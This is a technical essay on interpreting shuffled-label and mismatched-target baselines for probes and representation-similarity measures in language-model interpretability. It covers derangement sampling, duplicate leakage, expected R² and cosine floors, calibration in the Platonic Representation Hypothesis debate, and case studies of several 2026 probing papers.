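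*Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes a small model at 32 points during training, uses 20 shuffles for each word category. Its result for a category is significant at the 0.05 level only if the real accuracy beats all 20, so the paper treats the comparison as a check for confounds.

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, uses 200 shuffles. Ridge probes on five sets of model representations predict the scores of 636 short sentences, rated from −5 (despairing) to +5 (serene). For each shuffle, Zhao refits the probe on the same 20 train-test splits. The real $R^2$ ranges from 0.63 to 0.79, but all five p-values are 0.00498, the minimum possible with 200 shuffles. Once a probe beats every shuffle, a higher $R^2$ can't lower its p-value, so readers need both numbers to compare probes.

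The minimum p-value also limits how many tests a study can run. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple testing, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 200 shuffles, the corrected p-value can fall below 0.05 when a study tests ten layers but not when it tests eleven, even if the probe beats every shuffle at every layer. One solution is to draw more shuffles. Another is to pick the best layer for each shuffle as well as for the real pairing, which gives a single p-value for the whole search. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this when they look for the most similar pair of layers in two neural networks. They draw arbitrary shuffles and use the $(b+1)/(K+1)$ formula.

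Even the lowest possible p-value does not rule out other explanations. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe for divergent ways of responding in a 70-billion-parameter model beats all 200 shuffles at every layer from 16 onward, with a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866. But a probe on a far smaller model, which never produced the responses, reaches 0.72 from the same prompts. The first probe may therefore be detecting, in large part, a property of the prompts.

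### How to draw a derangement

The simplest way to generate a derangement is rejection sampling, which draws arbitrary shuffles until one has no fixed points. About 37% of shuffles pass, so it takes about 2.7 attempts on average, and every derangement is equally likely. *Random derangements and the Ewens Sampling Formula* (2020) covers this approach and faster variants, though speed is unlikely to matter for a few thousand items.

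A cyclic shift is even simpler. Every item gets the target of the item $k$ places further down the list, and the last $k$ items get the first $k$ targets. Any shift other than zero is a derangement. But a shift can leave items with targets close to their own, because datasets often have a meaningful order. If 500 evenly spaced ratings are sorted from lowest to highest and predicted perfectly, the predictions still have a correlation of 0.988 with the targets after a shift of one place, since nearly every item gets its neighbor's rating. Files that group questions by topic and recordings ordered in time have a milder version of this problem.

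Putting the items in random order first removes the danger. It also allows a valid test that uses only derangements and the real order, because the $n$ cyclic shifts, including the shift of zero, form a group. In the four-item example, the three nonzero shifts score −0.2, −0.6 and −0.2, with a mean of −1/3, and including the real order, which scores 1, raises the mean to 0. With only $n$ shifts, the lowest possible p-value is $1/n$, which is 0.002 for 500 items but 0.05 for 20, just meeting the usual threshold.

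Sattolo's algorithm produces a derangement in one pass without rejections. It goes from the last position to the second and swaps the target at each position with one from a randomly chosen earlier position. An ordinary shuffling algorithm does almost the same but also lets a target stay where it is. Sattolo's version always links all the items in a single loop, so with four items it misses the three of the nine derangements in which two separate pairs swap targets. As Mendonça notes, single loops make up only about $e/n$ of all derangements, or roughly 0.5% for 500 items. The restriction doesn't change the mean score, because each item is still equally likely to get any other item's target.

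Mendonça proposes two methods that can also produce the other derangements. One starts from a single loop and makes random swaps, skipping any that would create a fixed point. In tests with 64 items, attempting twice as many swaps as items brought the mix of loops very close to the expected one. The other method fills the positions one by one from the remaining targets, and occasionally has to restart because the last item is left with its own target.

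### Duplicates and paraphrases

A derangement only guarantees that no item keeps its own target. Suppose 500 items consist of 20 questions in 25 wordings each, and all the wordings of a question have nearly the same rating. For each item, 24 of the other 499 are wordings of the same question, so a derangement gives about 24 items a nearly correct target. If the score is the share of correct predictions and the probe is very accurate, this adds almost five percentage points to the baseline score.

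The solution is to derange the questions instead of the items. Each of the 20 questions draws a different question, and its 25 wordings get the ratings of the question it drew. If the groups differ in size, a researcher can list the items group by group, with the groups in random order, and shift the targets cyclically by the size of the largest group. No item gets a target from its own group, provided that no group contains more than half of the items. Redrawing arbitrary shuffles until one has no matches within a group works for pairs of duplicates, but soon becomes impractical as groups get larger. With many groups of ten, only about one shuffle in 22,000 qualifies.

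Deranging by question also makes the negative bias larger. If all the wordings of a question share one target, the mean correlation is $-r/19$ instead of $-r/499$, because the number of questions takes the place of the number of items.

Two unrelated answers that both have a rating of 4 are not duplicates in this sense, and the shuffle should be free to exchange their targets. Forbidding such exchanges would badly distort the floor. With two equally common target values, every item would have to take the opposite value, and the mean correlation would be $-r$. With five, it would be $-r/4$. Groups should therefore depend on where the items come from, such as a shared question or source text, and not on their target values.

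Duplicates are a bigger problem for significance tests. Shuffling the 500 items individually gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.045. But if the predictions also barely differ between wordings, there are effectively only 20 independent observations, and the standard deviation should be 0.23. A correlation of 0.2 could then easily be due to chance, yet the item-level shuffle would place it more than four standard deviations from zero.

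*Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* describes the same problem in brain imaging, where differences between subclasses inflate a classifier's accuracy. It recommends switching the labels of all the trials in a subclass together. For the 20 questions, this means shuffling whole questions. The test should use arbitrary shuffles so that the set of shuffles remains a group. With only four questions, for example, there are 24 possible orders, so the p-value can't go below 1/24, or about 0.042.

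Shuffling whole questions also helps to detect leakage when the researcher refits the probe and the training and test sets contain different wordings of the same question. All the wordings get roughly the same wrong rating, so a probe that can identify the question can predict that rating, and the floor rises. Hewitt and Liang's control task works the same way. Shuffling the items one by one would hide the leak, because the floor would stay near zero.

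## Why the shuffled score is not always zero

Leakage is only one reason a floor can differ from zero. Even with clean data, a probe refitted on shuffled pairs can have an average R² of −0.25, and two unrelated vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.75. These values follow from the score and the fitting method, so researchers can often calculate them in advance. If the measured floor is far from the calculated one, something else is probably affecting it.

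### Refitting the probe on shuffled pairs

Suppose a researcher shuffles the ratings of $n$ training items and fits an ordinary least-squares probe with $p$ features. Assume the items are independent, the features are normally distributed, and $n > p+1$. To keep the algebra short, also assume that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the features and ratings have a known average of zero. Let $V$ be the variance of the ratings.

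The shuffled ratings have nothing to do with the features, so the best possible weights are all zero. But least squares fits the chance patterns in the training items, which gives each weight an average variance of $V/(n-p-1)$. The prediction for a new item adds up $p$ features times their weights, so its variance is $pV/(n-p-1)$. This variation is unrelated to the item's rating and simply adds to the error. Always guessing the average has a mean squared error of $V$, so

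$$R^2_{\text{shuffled}} \approx 1 - \frac{V + pV/(n-p-1)}{V} = -\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

With 100 features and 501 training items, the floor is −100/400, or −0.25. (If the probe also estimates the averages, the denominator becomes $n-p-2$, which barely changes the floor here.) With 201 training items the floor would be −1, and with 10,101 it would be −0.01.

A negative score on the real pairing can therefore be evidence of a signal. If the best linear formula explains 10% of the variance in the ratings, the same calculation gives an expected R² of −0.125 for 100 features and 501 items. This is worse than a constant guess but better than the probe's floor of −0.25. If the shuffled scores cluster tightly around −0.25, the activations carry information about the ratings, but the probe needs more data or a stronger penalty to use it.

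The formula doesn't apply to the example with 800 training items and 2,048 activation dimensions, because many sets of weights fit the training ratings perfectly. Software usually returns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the floor is then $-n/(p-n-1)$, or about −0.64. When $p$ and $n$ are nearly equal, the floor can be far below −1.

Ridge regression brings the floor back towards zero. The effect is easiest to calculate for 100 features that have variance 1 and are exactly uncorrelated across 500 training items. Ridge then multiplies every least-squares weight by $n/(n+\lambda)$. The last column of this table assumes that the best linear formula explains 30% of the variance:

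| Penalty λ | R² with shuffled pairs | R² with real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 500 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| 4,500 | −0.002 | 0.056 |
| 49,500 | −0.00002 | 0.006 |

(The first floor is −0.20 instead of −0.25 because this example has no chance correlations between features.)

As the regularization strength λ grows, both columns approach zero, the score of a constant guess. This happens with any data, so a shuffled score of zero from a very strongly regularized probe is not evidence about the data.

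The floor also depends on whether the researcher chooses λ again after each shuffle. Cross-validation on shuffled pairs will usually pick a very large λ, since there is nothing to learn, and the floor will be close to zero. Keeping the λ of 500 chosen for the real pairs gives a floor of −0.05. Choosing again is fairer, because the real score also benefited from choosing λ to suit its data. But if the largest candidate is 1,000, the average floor in this example can't rise above about −0.02.

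### Keeping the probe and changing the target

In a mismatched-target baseline, the probe has already learned the real relationship, so its predictions vary with the input. This variation lowers its score when the targets are wrong.

Assume that the probe is calibrated, which means that answers with a predicted rating of 4 have an average rating of 4, and so on for every prediction. Let $W$ be the variance of the predictions. For a calibrated probe, the errors are unrelated to the predictions, so the mean squared error is $V - W$ and the real R² is $W/V$. Now compare each prediction with the rating of an unrelated answer. The two vary independently around the same average, so the mean squared error is $V + W$, and

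$$R^2_{\text{mismatched}} \approx 1 - \frac{V + W}{V} = -\frac{W}{V} = -R^2_{\text{real}}.$$

A calibrated probe with an R² of 0.3 thus has a floor of about −0.3, and a better probe has a lower floor. The first probe's predictions have a correlation of about 0.55 with the right targets and about 0 with the wrong ones. With 200 held-out items, using only derangements lowers its R² floor slightly, to −0.303, for the reason given in the previous section.

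Subtracting the shuffled score of −0.3 from the real score of 0.3 would give 0.6, twice the share of variance the probe explains. A reader might also take −0.3 to mean that the probe is systematically wrong about the mismatched answers, when its predictions are unrelated to them.

The result changes if the probe isn't calibrated. If we double the distance of every prediction from the average, the real R² drops from 0.3 to 0 and the shuffled R² falls to −1.2. If we halve the distance instead, as an excessive ridge penalty might, the real R² is 0.225 and the shuffled R² is −0.075. The correlations are the same in all three cases, so correlation is easier to interpret for a mismatched-target baseline.

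### Cosine similarity and the shared mean

When the targets are vectors, the floor can be well above zero. Suppose every target vector is the sum of a shared mean $\mu$, with a squared length of 3, and its own deviation from that mean. The deviations have a total variance of 1, summed over all dimensions. For two unrelated targets, the deviations cancel out on average and the dot product is about 3. Each vector has a squared length of about 3 + 1 = 4, so

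$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance. This assumes that the variance is spread over many dimensions. The lengths and dot products are then close to their averages for nearly every pair.

A probe that always predicts the mean has learned nothing about individual items, yet it scores higher than a randomly chosen real target. Its cosine similarity with a target is about $\sqrt{3/4}$, or 0.87, because only one of the two vectors has a random deviation.

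For a calibrated probe that explains 30% of the variance, the cosine similarity is about 0.91 with the right targets and 0.83 with the wrong ones. If the researcher first subtracts the training mean from predictions and targets, the values become 0.55 and 0. The predictions are equally informative either way, but without centering most of the score comes from the shared mean. (After centering, the constant guess is a zero vector, for which cosine similarity is undefined.)

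Some similarity scores avoid the problem by design. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* compares two sets of sentence vectors by finding each item's nearest neighbor in one set and looking up that neighbor's distance rank in the other. If the sets are unrelated, the neighbor ranks halfway down the list on average, which the formula converts to a score of 0. Randomly paired sentences also scored 0 in the study.

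Another wrong pairing in the study did have an effect. To remove syntactic information, the researchers averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern and removed each sentence vector's component along that average. As a control, they used the average for a different pattern. Similarity between sentences with matching syntax still fell, in some cases most strongly in the middle layers. The researchers do not explain this, but the averages for different patterns may share a component, as the vectors above do.

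### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Floors have also become central to a debate about whether neural networks are growing more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that the representations of different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text.

Part of the evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processes the images, a language model processes the captions, and a similarity score measures whether the two models organize the items in the same way. The score requires no probe, but it depends on how images and captions are paired, so shuffling the captions gives a baseline.

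Two particularly important scores are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. CKA is a global measure that is high when items that are similar in one model also tend to be similar in the other, across all pairs of items. Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap is a local measure. It is the fraction of each item's $k$ nearest neighbors that the two models have in common, usually with $k = 10$.

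Gröger and colleagues calculated what to expect from unrelated representations. CKA is based on the covariance between every feature of one model and every feature of the other. Suppose the models have $d_x$ and $d_y$ features, all independent with variance 1. Each covariance is zero on average, but in a sample of $n$ items its square averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ covariances, so the sum of their squares, called the cross-covariance energy, has an expected value of

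$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

CKA divides this energy by a measure of the covariances within each model. The resulting floor grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of features to items while that ratio is small. For two models with 1,024 independent features each and 1,024 items, the floor is about 0.5. With 4,096 features each and the same number of items, it is about 0.8. Larger models usually have more features, so their CKA can increase even if their representations are no more alike.

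Real activations have lower floors because their features are correlated. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}.$$

The participation ratio (PR) measures the effective number of dimensions along which a model's activations vary. If both models have a PR of 50, the floor with 1,024 items is about 0.05, however many features the models have.

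The expected shuffled score is much simpler to calculate for nearest-neighbor overlap. After a shuffle, an item's ten neighbors in the language model are effectively a random ten of the other 1,023 items. Each has a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being among the item's ten neighbors in the vision model. With $k = 10$ neighbors and $n = 1{,}024$ items, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, or just under 0.01, regardless of the models' width.

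### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they compare them all and report the highest score. A 24-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 768 layer pairs, and the highest of that many scores can easily be above zero by chance, even on shuffled data.

If the scores were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of 100 would be about 2.5σ above the average and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit that doesn't require independence. For $M$ layer pairs with the same average μ under shuffling, the expected maximum is at most $\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $C$ is a constant and σ now describes how quickly high scores become rare. In their simulations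 with pure noise, the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

Reporting the best of many layers also raises the shuffled score of a regression probe. With 200 held-out answers, the correlation at a single layer after a shuffle has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Across 30 layers, the highest shuffled correlation would average about 0.14 if the layers were independent. A best-layer correlation of 0.15 with the real pairing would then be unremarkable, even though it is more than two standard deviations from zero for a layer chosen in advance.

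To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole selection for every shuffle:

1. Shuffle the items once and apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model.
2. Recompute the score for every layer pair.
3. Keep the highest score, whichever layers it comes from.
4. Repeat at least 200 times.

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighboring layers, which affects how high the maximum can get. Shuffling only the layer pair that scored highest on the real data would give too low a baseline, because its real score was selected as the highest of hundreds and its shuffled score was not. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum is also not enough, because in the simulations that maximum still rose with the number of layers.

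Gröger and colleagues then turn the result into a "calibrated score", which has nothing to do with calibrated predictions. They combine the real score $s$ with the shuffled ones and use the 95th percentile of this set as a threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores in ascending order. If the highest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

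For example, a real score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20. A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. Because the threshold is the 95th percentile instead of the average, at least 95% of comparisons between unrelated models get a calibrated score of exactly 0.

### Which convergence results survived

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation that the hypothesis predicts between the score and the language model's capability.

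| Measure | Type | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | Global | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | Global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 10 | Local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbor overlap, k = 100 | Local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of vectors matches another after the best rotation. It was expensive to compute, so its row covers only 48 of the pairs.)

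The local trends are almost unchanged, while the global ones are much weaker. Gröger and colleagues conclude that global convergence "largely disappears", which seems a little strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. All 204 pairs are still significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. So the calibration casts doubt on whether global similarity increases with capability, but not on whether some global similarity exists.

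Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbors, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items. The raw scores were near 1, which would mean almost perfect agreement, but the calibrated scores were about zero. The models therefore agree on which items are neighbors but not on how close they are. Their revised claim is that networks are converging on shared local neighborhood relationships, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. Tests with video models gave the same pattern.

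### Objections to the recalibration

Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but Shi and colleagues argue that the evidence against global convergence is weaker than it looks. They object to the threshold for the best layer pair. In a shuffled run, the highest CKA usually comes from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which have the highest floors, but the highest real score may come from different layers.

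Suppose a small language model has a best real score of 0.30 and a larger one has a best real score of 0.34, both at layers with a floor of 0.05. The highest floor at any layer is 0.10 in the small model and 0.20 in the larger one. If we ignore random variation, each model's threshold is its highest floor, so the calibrated score falls from 0.22 in the small model to 0.18 in the larger one. If we used the floor of the best-scoring layer instead, the calibrated score would rise from 0.26 to 0.31.

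Shi and colleagues found that the threshold did follow the highest floor in four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA within a family, averaged over vision models:

| Model family | Trend in best-layer CKA, raw | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
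| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

That seems right, though their evidence for convergence is also fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three model sizes each, so no trend in either family could be statistically significant. When the researchers changed how they normalized the activations, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers flipped from 0.70 to −1.00, as did the direction of the trend in neighbor overlap. They had also predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but it fell to −0.88.

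The two groups' results for unbiased CKA are hard to reconcile. Unbiased CKA averages exactly zero under shuffling, and with 1,024 items its standard deviation is only about 0.0014, so calibration should hardly affect it. Shi and colleagues report that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in every family, but in Gröger and colleagues' results the trend drops from 0.65 to −0.01. The groups measure trends differently, which may explain part of the gap.

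The calibration is still valid as a significance test despite this objection. If a study asks whether any layer of one model matches any layer of another better than chance, the threshold has to account for every layer that could have produced the best match. Comparing the sizes of calibrated scores across models is riskier, because the threshold may reflect layers that weren't involved in the real match.

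Another criticism is that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared global and local measures. Their global measure, CKA, also depends on distances, while their local measure, neighbor overlap, depends only on which items are close. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore tested a global measure that ignores distances. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. With the same calibration, this overlap still generally increased with model capacity. It weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to agree. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the result is mostly local.

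Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the surviving local trend in *Back into Plato's Cave*. When they looked for each item's ten nearest neighbors in much larger collections, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The floor can't explain this drop, because subtracting it changes the scores by less than 0.01. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

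The ten nearest neighbors among 15 million items are much closer matches than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test requires agreement on finer details. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbors grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. Shi and colleagues agree that the change in scale explains at least part of the drop.

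Both the overlap and its floor shrink as the collection grows, but the floor shrinks faster. The overlap is about 14 times its floor in the small collection and thousands of times its floor in the large one. Dividing by the floor would therefore show a large increase in similarity, while subtracting it would show a large decrease. Koepke and colleagues prefer the absolute overlap because identical representations would have the same neighbors at every scale. The absolute overlap is the better measure for a claim about convergence on a single representation.

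### How to report a floor

A single number such as "shuffled R² = −0.05" is hard to interpret. For the 30-layer example, a more useful report might read: "Over 200 shuffles, the best held-out correlation across layers averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04 and a 95th percentile of 0.16. We chose the layer and λ again for each shuffle, using the same procedure as for the real data."

The average of the shuffled scores is the baseline, and their spread is needed to judge whether the real score is unusual. That spread should be the standard deviation of the individual shuffled scores. The standard error of their average is about 14 times smaller with 200 shuffles, so using it by mistake would make almost any real score look unusual. For a maximum over layers, the 95th percentile is also helpful because the shuffled scores are often skewed.

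The report should define the score precisely enough for readers to calculate the expected floor. For R², they need to know which average is in the denominator and whether the researcher refitted the probe. For cosine similarity, they need to know whether the researcher subtracted the mean, and from which vectors.

Finally, the report should state whether the layer and regularization were chosen again for each shuffle. If λ was chosen again, giving the range of candidates and how often the largest was selected helps, since a floor of zero may only mean that the penalty was very strong. If the layer was chosen again, the real score and floor for one layer fixed in advance are also useful, because layers with high floors can dominate the shuffled maximum. The uncorrected real score should appear next to any calibrated one, so readers can see whether a trend comes from the score or from the threshold.

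## Three studies with shuffled scores near zero

Even a properly reported floor needs interpreting. In three 2026 studies, researchers fitted regressions to language-model activations and used a shuffle to check that their results were real. The scores did depend on the pairing, but the researchers' preferred explanation is only one of several possible reasons.

### Vector algebra in word puzzles

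*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* tests six language models on short puzzles. Each prompt has five solved examples, such as countries with their capitals, and then a country whose capital the model has to supply. Other tasks use antonyms, synonyms, English and French words, products and companies, or people and sports. The hypothesis is that models solve these puzzles by vector algebra, meaning that the activation for an answer is roughly a weighted sum of the activations for the question word and the separator (a colon).

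The researchers found the 30 directions along which each model's activations vary most. For every layer and direction, they fitted

$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma,$$

where $q$, $s$ and $a$ are the positions of the question word, separator and answer along that direction. There are 200 prompts with five examples each, so every regression has 1,000 items. The average of the three best R² values was between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task. With shuffled answers, it was 0.01 or 0.02.

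The researchers describe no split between training and test items, so these R² values don't appear to come from held-out data. Scoring the training items would be a serious problem for a probe with 2,048 weights, but this regression has only two weights and a constant. On shuffled data, fitting and scoring the same 1,000 items gives an average R² of 2/999, or 0.002, so overfitting can't explain a score of 0.97.

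Picking the three best values has a larger effect. GPT-J, one of the models, has 28 layers, which makes 840 regressions, one for each combination of layer and direction. If these were independent, the three best shuffled R² values would average about 0.013, in line with the reported floor. The comparison is fair because the shuffled scores went through the same selection, but a score of 0.97 describes only the best few of the 840 regressions.

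The shuffle is less helpful for explaining why those directions score so well. The question word, separator and answer of each example sit close together in the prompt. Suppose each token's value along some direction is the number of its example, from 1 to 5, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.05. The values for the question word and separator then predict the answer's value with an R² of about 0.96, even if the direction has nothing to do with capitals. Shuffling the answers across all examples also reduces this R² to about zero.

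As a further control, the researchers replaced each answer with a neutral token from the same prompt, such as a line break or the letter Q. R² was between 0.02 and 0.09, which is some evidence against explaining the original result by a property that the whole prompt shares. It is weaker evidence against explaining it by position, because the researchers don't say whether the neutral token came from the same example as the answer. Mixing several kinds of token also adds variation that the question word and separator can't predict.

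They also ran an intervention, which is better evidence that the directions matter. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, pushing the activation at the last separator along the three best directions changed the model's answer in at least 70% of trials. An equally large push along the three worst directions changed it in at most 25%. However, we would expect the same result if the best directions carried information about position or format that the model depends on.

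### One reader's brain activity

Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026), in *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, asked whether a language model's activations can predict how a particular person's brain responds to a word. They used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, from 30 people reading sentences. For each reader, they trained a ridge probe on the activations of a Qwen model, reduced to 50 numbers per word. They also trained one shared probe on everyone's data, and scored both kinds by rank correlation on held-out sentences. These are the average correlations for high-frequency ("high-gamma") brain activity:

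| Input to the probes | Individual probes | Shared probe | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen activations | 0.183 | 0.020 | 0.163 |
| Qwen activations, responses shuffled among words | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| A fixed random vector for each word | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.057 | −0.006 | 0.063 |

The shuffled scores show that the individual probes don't get their advantage just by fitting each person's noise. The random vectors test whether a probe can do well just by recognizing repeated words, and their advantage of 0.006 was not statistically significant. GloVe vectors contain information about meaning, but a word has the same vector in every sentence. They gave a statistically significant advantage almost 40% as large as Qwen's. Some person-specific prediction is therefore possible without a language model, and the shuffled score doesn't show this.

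Subramanian and colleagues also removed from each reader's responses whatever they could predict from word frequency, word length, position in the sentence and surprisal (how unexpected a word is in its context). The individual score fell only slightly, from 0.183 to 0.169, but the shared probe's score rose from 0.020 to 0.057, so the advantage shrank from 0.163 to 0.112. For pupil size, it shrank from 0.19 to 0.06. One possible reason is that this step also subtracts each reader's average response, which may make it easier to fit one probe to 30 people. If so, part of the original advantage came from the shared probe's difficulty in fitting readers with different averages.

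A mismatched-target baseline is more relevant than a shuffle for showing that a probe is specific to one reader. The researchers ran one for pupil size, scoring each person's probe against other people's data. The average correlation was 0.143, well above zero, compared with 0.369 for the person's own data. The real gap may be smaller, because the 0.369 may include words from the probe's own training data. The cross-validated score for pupil size was only 0.261.

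### Beliefs about a hidden process

A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves among hidden states and produces a visible symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state, and these probabilities are called the belief. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes how to look for beliefs in a language model by fitting a linear map from its activations to those probabilities.

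Dai, Gao and colleagues applied this approach to Qwen3-1.7B in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026). The model was pretrained on ordinary text, and the symbols appeared only in its prompt. For each process, they generated 4,096 sequences of 2,049 symbols and used 80% of the sequences for training. They reduced the activations to a chosen number of principal components and fitted a ridge probe. For one process with three hidden states, a probe with 243 components recovered the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward.

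For the baseline, Dai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the training items only. They refitted the probe with the same number of components and the same ridge penalty, then scored it on test items paired with their true beliefs. The real and shuffled scores therefore use the same test set and so have the same R² denominator.

They plot the result without giving a number in the text, but we can estimate it with the formula in the previous section. If they fitted a separate probe at each position in the sequence, each probe had about 3,277 training items. Without a ridge penalty, the floor would be about −0.002 for 8 components and −0.08 for 243. With all 2,048 dimensions it would be about −1.7, and only a strong penalty could bring it close to zero.

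### What a near-zero floor rules out

A refitted probe has the same activations, the same number of weights and the same scoring formula as the original. If any of these could produce the real score regardless of the pairing, the shuffled score would be high as well. A floor near zero therefore rules out the following explanations for a high score:

- The probe is so flexible that it would reach this held-out score with any targets.
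- The score contains an offset, like the shared mean that inflates cosine similarity.
- An error in the pipeline produces high scores whatever the pairing, for example because the researcher accidentally scores a flexible probe on its training items.

This works only if the researcher shuffles before the step that contains the error. Suppose a researcher wants to predict 1,000 ratings and keeps the 20 activation dimensions that correlate best with them. If the researcher uses all 1,000 items to choose the dimensions, including the test items, the probe will have a positive held-out score even when the ratings are random. Shuffling the ratings first and choosing the dimensions again would reveal the mistake, because the floor would be clearly above zero. Choosing the dimensions first and then shuffling would hide it. (Dai and colleagues computed their components without using the beliefs,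 so their study doesn't have this problem.)

Some researchers conclude more from a shuffle than it can support. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled labels, the average AUC over all layers is 0.488. The researchers conclude that the probe detects "the correctness signal, not spurious structure in the hidden states". But if questions from one specialty are harder than the rest, a probe that detects only the specialty will also score higher than the shuffled baseline.

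*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports a real AUC of 0.793 and a shuffled average of 0.502 on one set of brain recordings. The paper is more careful in its conclusion, stating only that the score of this particular probe depends on the labels.

### What it leaves open

Covariates are the most common alternative explanation, because shuffling breaks the target's link to every property of the item. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) illustrates this with probes that predict chemical properties from a model's representations of molecules. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, R² fell to about zero. But the directions the probes learned from the real labels were much closer than random directions to the directions for known confounds.

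The words in a text may be enough to predict the target, so Yu and colleagues added a lexical control to their shuffle. This control is a probe whose only inputs are weighted counts of short character strings in the scenario. If it does as well as the main probe, the wording may explain the whole score. A shuffle can't test this because it would lower both probes' scores to the same baseline.

The activations may also contain the information before training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models with four states and grouped the activations into four clusters. On the easiest sequences, the transition rates between clusters differed from the true rates by 0.114. Shuffling the cluster labels raised the error to 0.379, but an untrained transformer had an error of only 0.120, so the gap between real and shuffled labels is not good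 evidence that the transformer had learned how the process moves. Ridge probes also recovered beliefs about the hidden state with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93, but the trained activations had no reliable advantage over untrained ones, and a probe that used only the last four symbols did at least as well.

Finally, the model may not use the information. Dai and colleagues tested for this with activation patching. They replaced an activation with one from a different sequence and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the belief with a high R², but the prediction did not change to match even when they replaced the entire activation.

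### A perfect score from duplicates

Duplicate items can produce a high held-out score and a floor of zero even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a dataset has 200 questions, each in two nearly identical wordings. Each question gets a random number from 1 to 5, which applies to both wordings. One wording goes into the training set and the other into the test set.

The probe has enough weights to memorize the training items, and the two wordings have almost the same activation. It therefore predicts nearly the right number for every test item, and the held-out correlation is about 1.

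The researcher then shuffles all 400 numbers. Question 12, which had a 4 in both wordings, might now have a 2 in the training set and a 5 in the test set. The refitted probe still recognizes the question and predicts 2, but this no longer helps. Here is what happens under different shuffles:

| Pairing | Average held-out correlation |
|---|---|
| True numbers | About 1 |
| All 400 numbers shuffled individually | About 0 |
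| Only the training numbers shuffled | About 0 |
| Numbers shuffled among questions, same number for both wordings | About 1 |

Shuffling only the training numbers also hides the leak, because the test wording keeps its original number. Only the question-level shuffle described earlier reveals it.

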